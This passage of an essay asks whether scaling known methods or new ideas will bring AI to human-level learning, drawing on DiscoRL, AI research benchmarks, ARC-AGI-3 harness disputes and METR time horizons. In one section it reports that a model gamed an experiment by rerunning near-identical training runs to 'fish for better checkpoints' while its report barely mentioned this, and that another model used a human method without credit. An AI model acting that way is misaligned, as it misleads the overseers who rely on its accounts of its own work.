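Those are very different bets, and the first is much safer, because the literature contains thousands of methods. But somebody still has to find out which of them work at scale. If there are 1,000 candidates and a convincing test of each costs $10 million, testing them all would cost $10 billion, so choosing well matters a great deal. Counting every published method as known therefore favors the scale view, because it treats that choice as part of scaling. Hassabis uses "scaling" just as broadly, telling Kantrowitz that "scaling up" also involves innovation.

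### The record of past claims

Supporters of scale often point out that critics have repeatedly been wrong to say "this needs a new idea". Hassabis's lists of what AI still needs are a mild example. An earlier one, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, included reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. By April 2026, "reasoning" had become "long-term reasoning", but he still listed memory and consistency, both of which he had mentioned before.

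If nine such claims in a row had turned out to be wrong, Laplace's rule of succession would give a 10/11 chance that the next will be wrong too. But that rule assumes the next problem is like the previous ones, and researchers tend to solve the easier problems first. The problems still on the list are there partly because scaling hasn't solved them yet.

The record is also hard to judge. Critics rarely said exactly which idea was missing, so when a model later succeeded with a new training method, as happened with reasoning, both sides could claim to have been right. People also remember a confident prediction that failed within a year better than one that has not yet failed.

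Optimistic predictions have a poor record too. John Schulman told Patel that people greet a new model as AGI and then, after a month or so of use, start to find it dumb. Beren Millidge added that people keep expecting some achievement, such as winning at chess or solving hard mathematics, to change everything, but the effects turn out to be smaller. Both records show that people are bad at judging what an ability requires before a machine has it, which is a reason for less confidence in either view.

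### Meta-learning the learning rule

If an idea is missing, neither a person nor a general intelligence has to find it, since evolution produced the brain's learning algorithm without any understanding. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes an outer loop that searches for a reinforcement learning rule. This loop produces a rule for changing weights, which can then train other agents from scratch, whereas the outer loop of RL² produces an agent that learns in its hidden state.

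The rule, called DiscoRL, is itself a neural network, known as the meta-network. The search works like this:

1. A group of agents plays in many environments. Besides choosing actions, each agent outputs some extra numbers that have no assigned meaning.
2. The meta-network receives a stretch of an agent's play, including its outputs and the rewards that followed, and produces a target for each output.
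3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. After several such updates, the outer loop measures how much reward the agents earn and adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained with it earn more.

In a hand-designed algorithm, a person decides what the agent should predict, usually its total future reward. In DiscoRL, the outer loop gives the extra numbers the agent outputs whatever meaning helps agents learn. Oh and colleagues found that these numbers carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how evenly the agent's policy would soon spread probability across actions.

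The researchers trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, agents that learned with it averaged 13.86 across the middle half of their Atari results. That beat earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper. The rule also worked well on Procgen, the survival game Crafter, and the difficult dungeon game NetHack, none of which it had trained on. A second version, Disco103, trained on a more diverse set of 103 environments and performed even better.

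This is some of the best evidence that practice in many environments can produce something general. A rule learned on Atari worked in games with different graphics, goals and dynamics, whereas agents usually transfer much less. Adding more varied environments also improved the rule, as the scale view predicts. But the number and variety of environments rose together, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered more. The 46 additional environments included Procgen's 16 games, so those games were not new to Disco103.

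DiscoRL doesn't give agents human sample efficiency. Each new agent still starts with random weights and needs a lot of play. People also defined the space that the outer loop searched, by deciding that agents would learn by moving their outputs towards targets computed from recent play. Such a search could readily find a better rule of that kind, but a new way to store lessons for years might require a kind of memory outside that space.

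### Training agents to invent algorithms

A language model that writes code can search a wider space, because it can change almost any part of a learning algorithm. Training or improving such an agent requires many research problems, and existing collections contain 7 to 75. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a program that generates about 100 billion problems.

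In one example, the agent must write a reinforcement learning algorithm's network and its loss, the quantity that training reduces. It can experiment in two environments, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and the Atari game Freeway. DiscoGen then tests the algorithm in two others the agent was never told about. Testing on hidden problems matters because the agents' algorithms often did worse on them than on the problems the agents had experimented with.

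The number of tasks in one area of machine learning is

$$N = 6\,b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

Here $m$ is the number of parts of the algorithm that the agent might have to write, $d$ is the number of datasets or environments, and $b$ is the number of basic set-ups. The 6 comes from three ways of scoring and two ways of starting. The last bracket is the number of ways to divide the datasets into those for experiments, those for the hidden test and those left out. With one set-up, three parts and four datasets, there are already 6 × 7 × 50 = 2,100 tasks.

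Most of the billions of tasks are therefore new combinations of the same pieces, and as with Procgen's levels, their large number doesn't imply much variety. Still, when Goldie and colleagues tuned an agent's instructions on different numbers of tasks, the instructions tuned on a wider range worked better, even in areas of machine learning left out of the tuning. That experiment changed only the instructions, not the model's weights. Training the weights on such tasks with reinforcement learning would be meta-RL applied to research itself, and would test much more directly whether agents can learn to invent algorithms through practice.

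### Can language models have the idea?

Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by asking models to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was self-distillation policy optimisation, Hübotter and colleagues' method in which a model rereads its own attempt with feedback in its context. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but had no internet access.

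Neither model's method came close to the human one. On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also made training much slower. Adjusting for the slowdown reduces the figure to 15%, according to Owen and Bye (2026) in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned the repeats only in passing.

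Having the idea was only part of the difficulty. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were probably trained on the paper but still didn't fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, using a partial version of the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments.

The test covers a single, successful invention, and most human researchers given the same budget would probably also fail to match it. But other experiments had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found no fundamentally new method in its autonomous research runs, which used models including Fable 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones. That is a demanding standard for novelty, because the ingredients of reasoning models also resembled published ones.

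Models do much better when somebody else chooses the problem. In TasteVal, a benchmark by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a model designs experiments for eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and interprets the results. A separate agent, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, took the best attempt on each problem as the baseline, and measured

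$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{GPU hours the expert needed to reach a score}}{\text{GPU hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

The score is the final result of the model or the expert, whichever did worse. If the model takes 20 hours to reach that score and the expert takes 40, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

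The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months and showing no sign of speeding up. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching good results. The problems were also deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, and the models never had to decide which problem was worth solving.

TasteVal is consistent with Epoch AI's test. Opus 5.5 is newer than the two models that had to invent a method, and it was tested on problems where each experiment could bring a small improvement. A new training method may give no improvement until several parts work together.

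Choosing problems and approaches is harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers researchers later published. The models found the directions a field was taking more easily than the concrete approaches it adopted. Both benchmarks reward agreement with people, so they could give a low score to a model whose unusual idea was right.

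Reports from inside the laboratories suggest that AI is starting to contribute research ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every core idea in training GPT-6 Astra on text. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some ideas came out of conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another had the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and in safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

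OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they give the agents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. If the missing-ideas view is right, the remaining step to human-level generality is one of those shifts.

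If a model built with known methods found the missing idea, the missing-ideas view would be correct as stated, because the idea was necessary. But the scale view would have been the better practical guide, since laboratories could have reached human-level generality by scaling up known methods and having the resulting model do the research.

In mathematics, models have already helped to solve long-standing open problems, so a general inability to have new ideas can't be what holds them back. But a computer can check a formal proof without training anything, while the only convincing test of a learning method is to train something with it. Testing a method for lasting learning could take months. Eight three-month experiments in a row would take a human team two years, and a researcher 2.3 times as efficient a little over ten months. Running experiments in parallel would help only when they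 don't depend on each other's results.

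## What do existing benchmarks show about learning new tasks?

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to measure learning rather than skill. François Chollet began this series of puzzle benchmarks in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, now runs it. Between March and November 2026, the top score on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, rose from below 1% to 100%. The rise is hard to interpret because some of it came from the software around the models, and because developers had months to study the format.

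### ARC-AGI-1 and 2

In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test taker has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2.

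This remained true for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by brute-force search through hand-written operations, and language models did badly until they learned to reason step by step. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in 2025 reached 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The best commercial model scored 37.6% that December, according to ARC Prize. By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. In the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December, four teams passed 85%, and the winner reached 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, according to the winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*.

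The ARC Prize Foundation believes that familiarity with ARC-AGI explains part of the improvement. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received the grids as plain digits. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each digit stood for, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC-AGI's colour code.

This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC-AGI data, but not that it had seen the private test puzzles. It could do well without seeing them, because a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After training on millions of these puzzles, the model has little left to learn during the test because the test puzzles are so similar. Raventós and colleagues' networks learned to handle new regression problems in much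 the same way.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. In its prompt, the foundation tells the model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. A player might find that one key slides a block, that touching a certain patch changes the block's shape, and that the level ends when the shape matches a pattern in the corner. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

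The designers allowed only knowledge they consider basic to all people, such as simple geometry, gravity, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things act with a purpose. They ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of real things like keys, and conventions like green for "go". In Dubey and colleagues' platform game, people relied most on the expectation that there would be distinct objects worth visiting, and they can still use that expectation here.

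The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if the separate solutions take 400 and 600 lines, the games are too similar if a shared program needs 500 lines or fewer. The designers also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the easy opening levels.

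Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private, meaning the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so good results on the public games prove little.

This is a stricter test of novelty than AdA faced, since all of AdA's test tasks came from the generator that made its training tasks. But every game still has the same screen, the same few controls and the same turn-based format, so a developer who knows this can build thousands of similar ones.

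### What the score measures

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished it from fewest actions to most. The human baseline is the person in the middle, or the one just below the middle if an even number finished. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

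with a cap of 115%. An agent that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

Because of the squaring, an agent that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent is slow or that it is stuck. To save money, the foundation also stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline on a level. In practice, the agent in the example would have to stop after 50 actions and would score zero on that level. The lowest possible score for finishing a level is 4%.

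The foundation accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers finished it, so its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published play records that the average tester would have scored 48%. An agent can therefore score well below 100% and still learn these games as efficiently as an average person.

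Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can also write thousands of words of reasoning before each move without adding to its count. This suits a test of sample efficiency, which is about how much experience a model needs, but it leaves out how much computation the model uses.

The foundation revised the scoring soon after launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that in March the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers and the cap was 100%. The rules above are from the April version of the paper. The launch scores differ by a fraction of a percentage point between the two versions (Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25% in March and 0.50% in April), so the conclusion that models could hardly play still holds.

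### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
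| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

These are scores on the semi-private games. The May figure comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the September figures come from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The October and November figures come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and use the standard harness. ARC Prize lists only one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Its 97.72% for Fable 5.2 presumably comes from the more generous harness, since Faisal reports 81.2% for the same model with the standard one. Its 30.16% for Opus 5 comes from the standard harness, so the scores in ARC Prize's list probably aren't all directly comparable.

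Small changes to the set-up also make the early scores slightly uncertain. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of about 1.5%. It also announced a new version of the prompt, because GPT and Gemini models had behaved differently from others under the original.

### What the harness changes

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, remembers and can do in a test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two kinds. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself. The provider adapter uses the developer's own system to keep the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

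The dispute began in July, when OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. After every move, the standard harness deleted the model's reasoning, so the model had to work the game out again from a record of past moves and its brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old material. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

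OpenAI's 38.3% is for the public games, which are easier, so it isn't comparable with Opus 5's 30.2%, though many people compared them. OpenAI's result shows only the effect of the harness, which almost tripled the score of the same model on the same games.

The foundation had a good reason for its strict rule. In early tests, a team at Duke University built a harness for a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. So a harness can contain a person's solution to a particular game, which is not evidence of the model's ability. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied to OpenAI that settings are fair if every customer can use them and nobody designed them for the benchmark, but that custom-made harnesses are not. Since September, the foundation has published both kinds of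 score.

The gap between harnesses remained large for GPT-6 Astra. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Retaining memory mattered more than reasoning effort. We would expect this from the design of RL², because an agent that learns in its hidden state can't learn if that state keeps getting erased.

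The adapter makes comparisons between models and people fairer, because the human testers remembered their thinking from the previous move. Comparisons between models should not mix scores obtained with and without it. News reports in September often set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a gain of about 55 percentage points in under two months.

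The standard score measures how well a model does when it loses its reasoning and has to rely on its notes, which is roughly the position of an AI worker whose job has outgrown its context window. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on this score but comes second when both keep their reasoning, so writing useful notes is evidently a separate ability. Even the best model loses nearly a fifth of the possible score without its memory.

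(Some smaller discrepancies turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra 98.6% and its published one 99.99%. The first is the foundation's result at maximum effort, and the second is close to its 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the better setting. Chollet gave the standard score as 66% in a post, but the foundation's own table has 62.7%.)

### How the two views read the rise

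Supporters of scale can point to ARC-AGI-3, which tests almost exactly what meta-RL is supposed to produce. With its weights fixed, the agent has to experiment in an unfamiliar world, work out the rules and the goal, and use them. Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels by writing each game's rules as compact logical statements and inventing a shorthand to keep track of the state. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra. These models therefore build the kind of explicit world model that some people think AI needs, and they do it as they play.

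The result also undermines an argument that many people found convincing. In March, a score below 1% on games that people found easy looked like a sign that something basic was missing, but six months later scores were no longer that low. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained Astra, so nobody outside the company can be sure it used only known methods, but it hasn't announced a new kind of network or learning rule.

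The other side replies that the models may have learned this type of puzzle instead of how to learn. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. It could have paid people to label good moves, failed attempts and recoveries in similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and rule discovery. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained on the test games, and it hasn't explained the gain. Training on similar puzzles would be legitimate and commercially sensible, but the foundation counts it as overfitting.

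The best evidence on this point comes from Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Fable 5. On ARC-AGI-3, it had scored about 30%, compared with about 20% for Fable-class models, and had beaten its predecessor Opus 4.8 by far more than it did on Witness. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

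Stating a game's rules before playing it suggests a strong prior for games of that type, as one would expect after heavy training on the genre, and doesn't count as learning. However, Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, reasonably argued in defence that a puzzle made from familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be an accident. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

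So the gain was partly general and partly specific to the format. Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models, which improved a great deal in the environment they practiced in and a little in others. But the Witness result is for Opus 5, so we can't use it to determine how much of Astra's larger gain was general.

In September, Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, in which the company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one score. The model it replaced had the same score. TNW reports that Astra improved on long knowledge-work tasks but got worse at customer support in banking, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a general ability to learn, an eightfold rise on it might have come with gains on more of the other benchmarks. A supporter of scale could answer that most of those benchmarks measure knowledge and practised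 skill, which a better learner wouldn't necessarily have more of. I can't easily dismiss either reading on these numbers alone. Knoop, from the foundation, wrote of Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

Astra also cost more per game than people did. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each one they solved, so a person cost roughly $20 a game. The higher cost isn't evidence against Astra's sample efficiency, and prices tend to fall quickly. But a learner that needs this much computation for a game that takes a person about eight minutes would be expensive to keep learning for months.

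### What small systems can do

The competition uses the fully private games to test systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3. In a preview in summer 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. It mostly explored as many actions as it could, relying on chance to reach a solution. Faisal reports that in the December 2026 results, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and the Fields Model team, which won on ARC-AGI-2, came second, 1.4 points behind.

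These entries have to run offline, so they can't use the largest commercial models. At the halfway point, Tufa Labs was using a small open model that played by writing and running code. The third-placed entry at that point showed pictures of the board to an open model with 31 billion weights. According to ARC Prize, its author had written code to propose several moves and choose between them, but the best run used none of it.

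The entrants knew the format and prepared for it, so their scores aren't evidence of general intelligence, but they do show how much preparation can help. With a year of work on one genre, small teams got modest models to a score that no commercial model reached with the standard harness until November. Although the two tests use different games and rules, this rough comparison makes it more plausible that a large laboratory could have gained a lot from similar preparation.

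### Games made for people

Popular video games are a broader test because their designers didn't try to exclude culture, language or timing. AI GameStore, a benchmark from February 2026, has 100 games adapted from popular ones. On most of these adaptations, the best models scored less than 10% of the human average.

That gap was striking, but models improved quickly afterwards. The leading models in March 2026 couldn't play ARC-AGI-3 either, but by the autumn their successors could. The February scores are therefore weak evidence about what models can do now. They are better evidence that the weakness in early 2026 was real and extended beyond one unusual set of puzzles.

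Julian Togelius poses an even harder challenge, which is to make an AI system that can learn popular video games in about the time a person needs, without anyone building software for each game. A full commercial game has menus, maps, a story and skills that build on each other, and it takes far longer to learn than an ARC-AGI-3 game.

Learning whichever popular game comes out next remains an open challenge, though there has been some progress. OpenAI's July article mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen, and that it beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. *FireRed* is weak evidence of learning a new task, because it dates from 2004 and the internet is full of guides to it. *Slay the Spire 2* is stronger evidence, though it is a sequel and a player who knows the original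 has a head start. OpenAI doesn't give playing times for either game, and a few successes chosen by the developer or by fans don't show that a model could learn the next popular game.

### METR's time horizons

Supporters of scale most often cite METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models reached 27 hours in November 2026, but on a new and harder set of tasks. METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

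This is impressive, but a time horizon mainly measures skill. It is based on how long a task takes a person who already knows the trade, so it doesn't count the years that person spent learning or the model's training. Suppose two models can both complete a 27-hour programming task, but one has practised on a million similar tasks and the other has seen none. They have the same time horizon, although the second is a far better learner. In Chollet's formula, they differ in the denominator, which contains prior knowledge and experience, and METR doesn't try to measure either.

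The tasks are also mostly software tasks with answers that a program can check. Laboratories train their models most heavily on tasks of this kind, so a longer horizon may reflect more practice on similar tasks. Models also attempt each task separately, so METR's figure doesn't measure whether a model would do better on the tenth task in a series because of what it had learned from the first nine.

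Long tasks do require some learning. A 27-hour programming project involves unfamiliar code, wrong guesses and tests that fail for no obvious reason. A model that couldn't learn from these would get stuck long before the end. The growth in time horizons is therefore indirect evidence that the inner loop has improved, though we can't separate that improvement from the growth in skill.

Ordinary work is less tidy than METR's tasks, and November's models still fell short at it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its capabilities index and had scored 97.7% and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. An employee has had months to learn how the organisation works, while a model starts fresh, so a lack of lasting learning could explain part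 of the shortfall, though poor judgement could explain it just as well.

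## Which tests could tell insufficient scale from missing ideas?

Almost any benchmark score fits both views. A low score may result from too little training or from a missing mechanism, and a high score may come from a general ability to learn or from practice on similar tasks.

Low scores are hard to interpret. In a March 2026 survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues compared 82 approaches to the ARC-AGI puzzles and found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on combining rules. By November, the best model had reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The limit may have been only a lack of scale, or developers may have got round it by training on similar puzzles.

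Low scores can also come from flaws in the test. When physicists reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics benchmarks, they found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The rest had been marked wrong for reasons such as ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and bad grading.

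High scores are also hard to explain. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which typically takes a world-class expert nearly a day. It can't have memorised the answers, but the problems required known methods, and its accuracy hardly changed without internet access. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that the researchers thought the model might have absorbed much of the literature and couldn't fully rule out an influence from its training data.

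Developers often don't disclose what they trained a model on, so outsiders can't check. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason to build new versions of popular games instead of testing models on the originals. Keeping the test questions secret helps less than one might expect. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) found that language models trained on a benchmark's practice questions did nearly as well as models trained directly on its test questions, so the test questions evidently contained little that the practice questions didn't teach.

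### How far one score should move an observer

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{P(\text{scale} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{missing} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{scale})}{P(\text{missing})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{scale})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{missing})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the score is under each view. If the ratio is near 1, the score provides almost no evidence for either view.

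Suppose an observer thinks the two views are equally likely, and then a new model gets a high score on a new benchmark.

| Chance of a high score | If the scale view is right | If an idea is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model trained on similar tasks | 90% | 90% |
| The model did not | 50% | 10% |

The observer doesn't know whether the model trained on similar tasks, but puts the chance at 70% under either view. The chance of a high score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 on the scale view and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 on the missing-ideas view. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the observer's confidence in the scale view should rise only from 50% to 54%. If the developer had shown that the model never trained on similar tasks, the ratio would be 5 and confidence would rise to 83%.

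A low score is weaker evidence, even with full disclosure, because models that are still too small would fail even if the scale view is right. A low score would have a 50% chance under the scale view and a 90% chance under the missing-ideas view, which raises the probability of the missing-ideas view to only 64%.

### Why benchmarks rarely settle arguments about methods

Vinitsky (2026) argues in an August essay, *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, that the field can't yet compare algorithms reliably enough to find a missing idea that way. Researchers still rely heavily on variants of PPO, an algorithm about ten years old. Vinitsky attributes this to the lack of an agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results, and says better algorithms may well exist.

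The underlying problem is generalisation. Hardly anyone cares about Atari scores for their own sake, so a paper that reports an improvement on Atari implies that the improvement will carry over to some other problem, which it doesn't name. Readers can't check this, so they take the idea and ignore the numbers. They trust PPO because it has already worked in games, robotics and language models. Newer techniques such as GRPO became standard after someone used them in an impressive system, which doesn't show that they are better in general.

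Vinitsky suggests testing algorithms on a huge number of benchmarks, but admits that these may still not resemble the problems people care about. Such testing would also take a lot of computation, since even 50 repetitions of a training run can be too few for a statistically reliable comparison. Small comparisons can also rank algorithms in the wrong order. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) reports that an algorithm's rank with one amount of data doesn't reliably predict its rank with another, and that this led a line of research to wrong conclusions.

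This weakens both sides' evidence. A new algorithm that wins on a few benchmarks may not be the missing idea. If today's standard methods stop improving, the remedy may already be in an old paper whose results nobody knew how to interpret. The scale view would then be right under the rule that any method with a published success counts as known, but laboratories could still spend years scaling the wrong method.

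### Tests on which the views disagree

A more useful test looks at how performance changes when somebody changes the training.

| Test | Scale view predicts | Missing-ideas view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Increase environments and computation, then test on kinds of task left out of training | The gap between agents and people keeps shrinking | The gap levels off |
| Compare agents' learning curves with people's over tens of hours | Agents that trained on long enough trials keep pace | Agents fall behind, however long their training trials were |
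| Set a long series of tasks that build on one another | New skills take less and less practice, and old ones last | The benefit levels off, or old skills fade |
| Remove a family of environments from training | The agent soon learns the missing tasks anyway | The matching ability disappears until somebody restores the family |
| Train a model only on text from before a scientific discovery | A large enough model makes the discovery | The model applies the old theories but never finds the new one |

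One can accept some of the predictions in the last column without accepting them all. For example, someone who thinks that only lasting learning is missing could agree with the scale view on everything except the long series and perhaps the learning curves.

### Does the gap on new kinds of task close?

Let $n$ be the amount of training, with environments and computation growing together. A simple model of the gap between people's scores and an agent's is

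$$\text{gap} = c + a\,n^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how the gap shrinks, and $c$ is the floor, the gap that remains however large $n$ becomes. The scale view implies that $c$ is zero, and the missing-ideas view implies that it is above zero. Two invented curves, with $n$ counted in hundreds of environments, show how hard it can be to tell which is right. One has $c = 0$, $a = 60$ and $b = 0.2$, and the other has $c = 20$ points, $a = 40$ and $b = 0.35$.

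| Environments | Gap with no floor | Gap with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 24 |

The curves are still indistinguishable after a tenfold increase, and after a hundredfold increase they differ by four points, which noise could easily hide. The published experiments cover much less. EnvFactory went from 50 environments to 85, and the Adaptive Agent's scaling curves were measured on test tasks from the same generator as its training tasks.

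A laboratory that already trains a large agent would need little extra computation. If each run uses ten times as much computation as the one before, the three smaller runs together add only about 11% to what the largest uses. Building thousands of varied environments is harder, and so is keeping whole kinds of task out of every stage of training, including the training text.

The result could mislead in either direction. The gap might level off because the added environments were too similar to each other, or close because the "new" tasks resembled the old ones. Several independent groups should therefore choose the left-out tasks before training starts. If the gap stopped shrinking over two further tenfold increases, on several unrelated kinds of task, supporters of scale should become much less confident. Those who think ideas are missing should become much less confident if the gap kept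 shrinking over a thousandfold range.

### Learning for days instead of minutes

Existing comparisons between people and agents cover short periods. Ying and colleagues compared models with 106 people on the first two minutes of each game. In ARC-AGI-3, a person needs about eight minutes for a game. A large commercial video game takes tens of hours, and learning a trade takes thousands.

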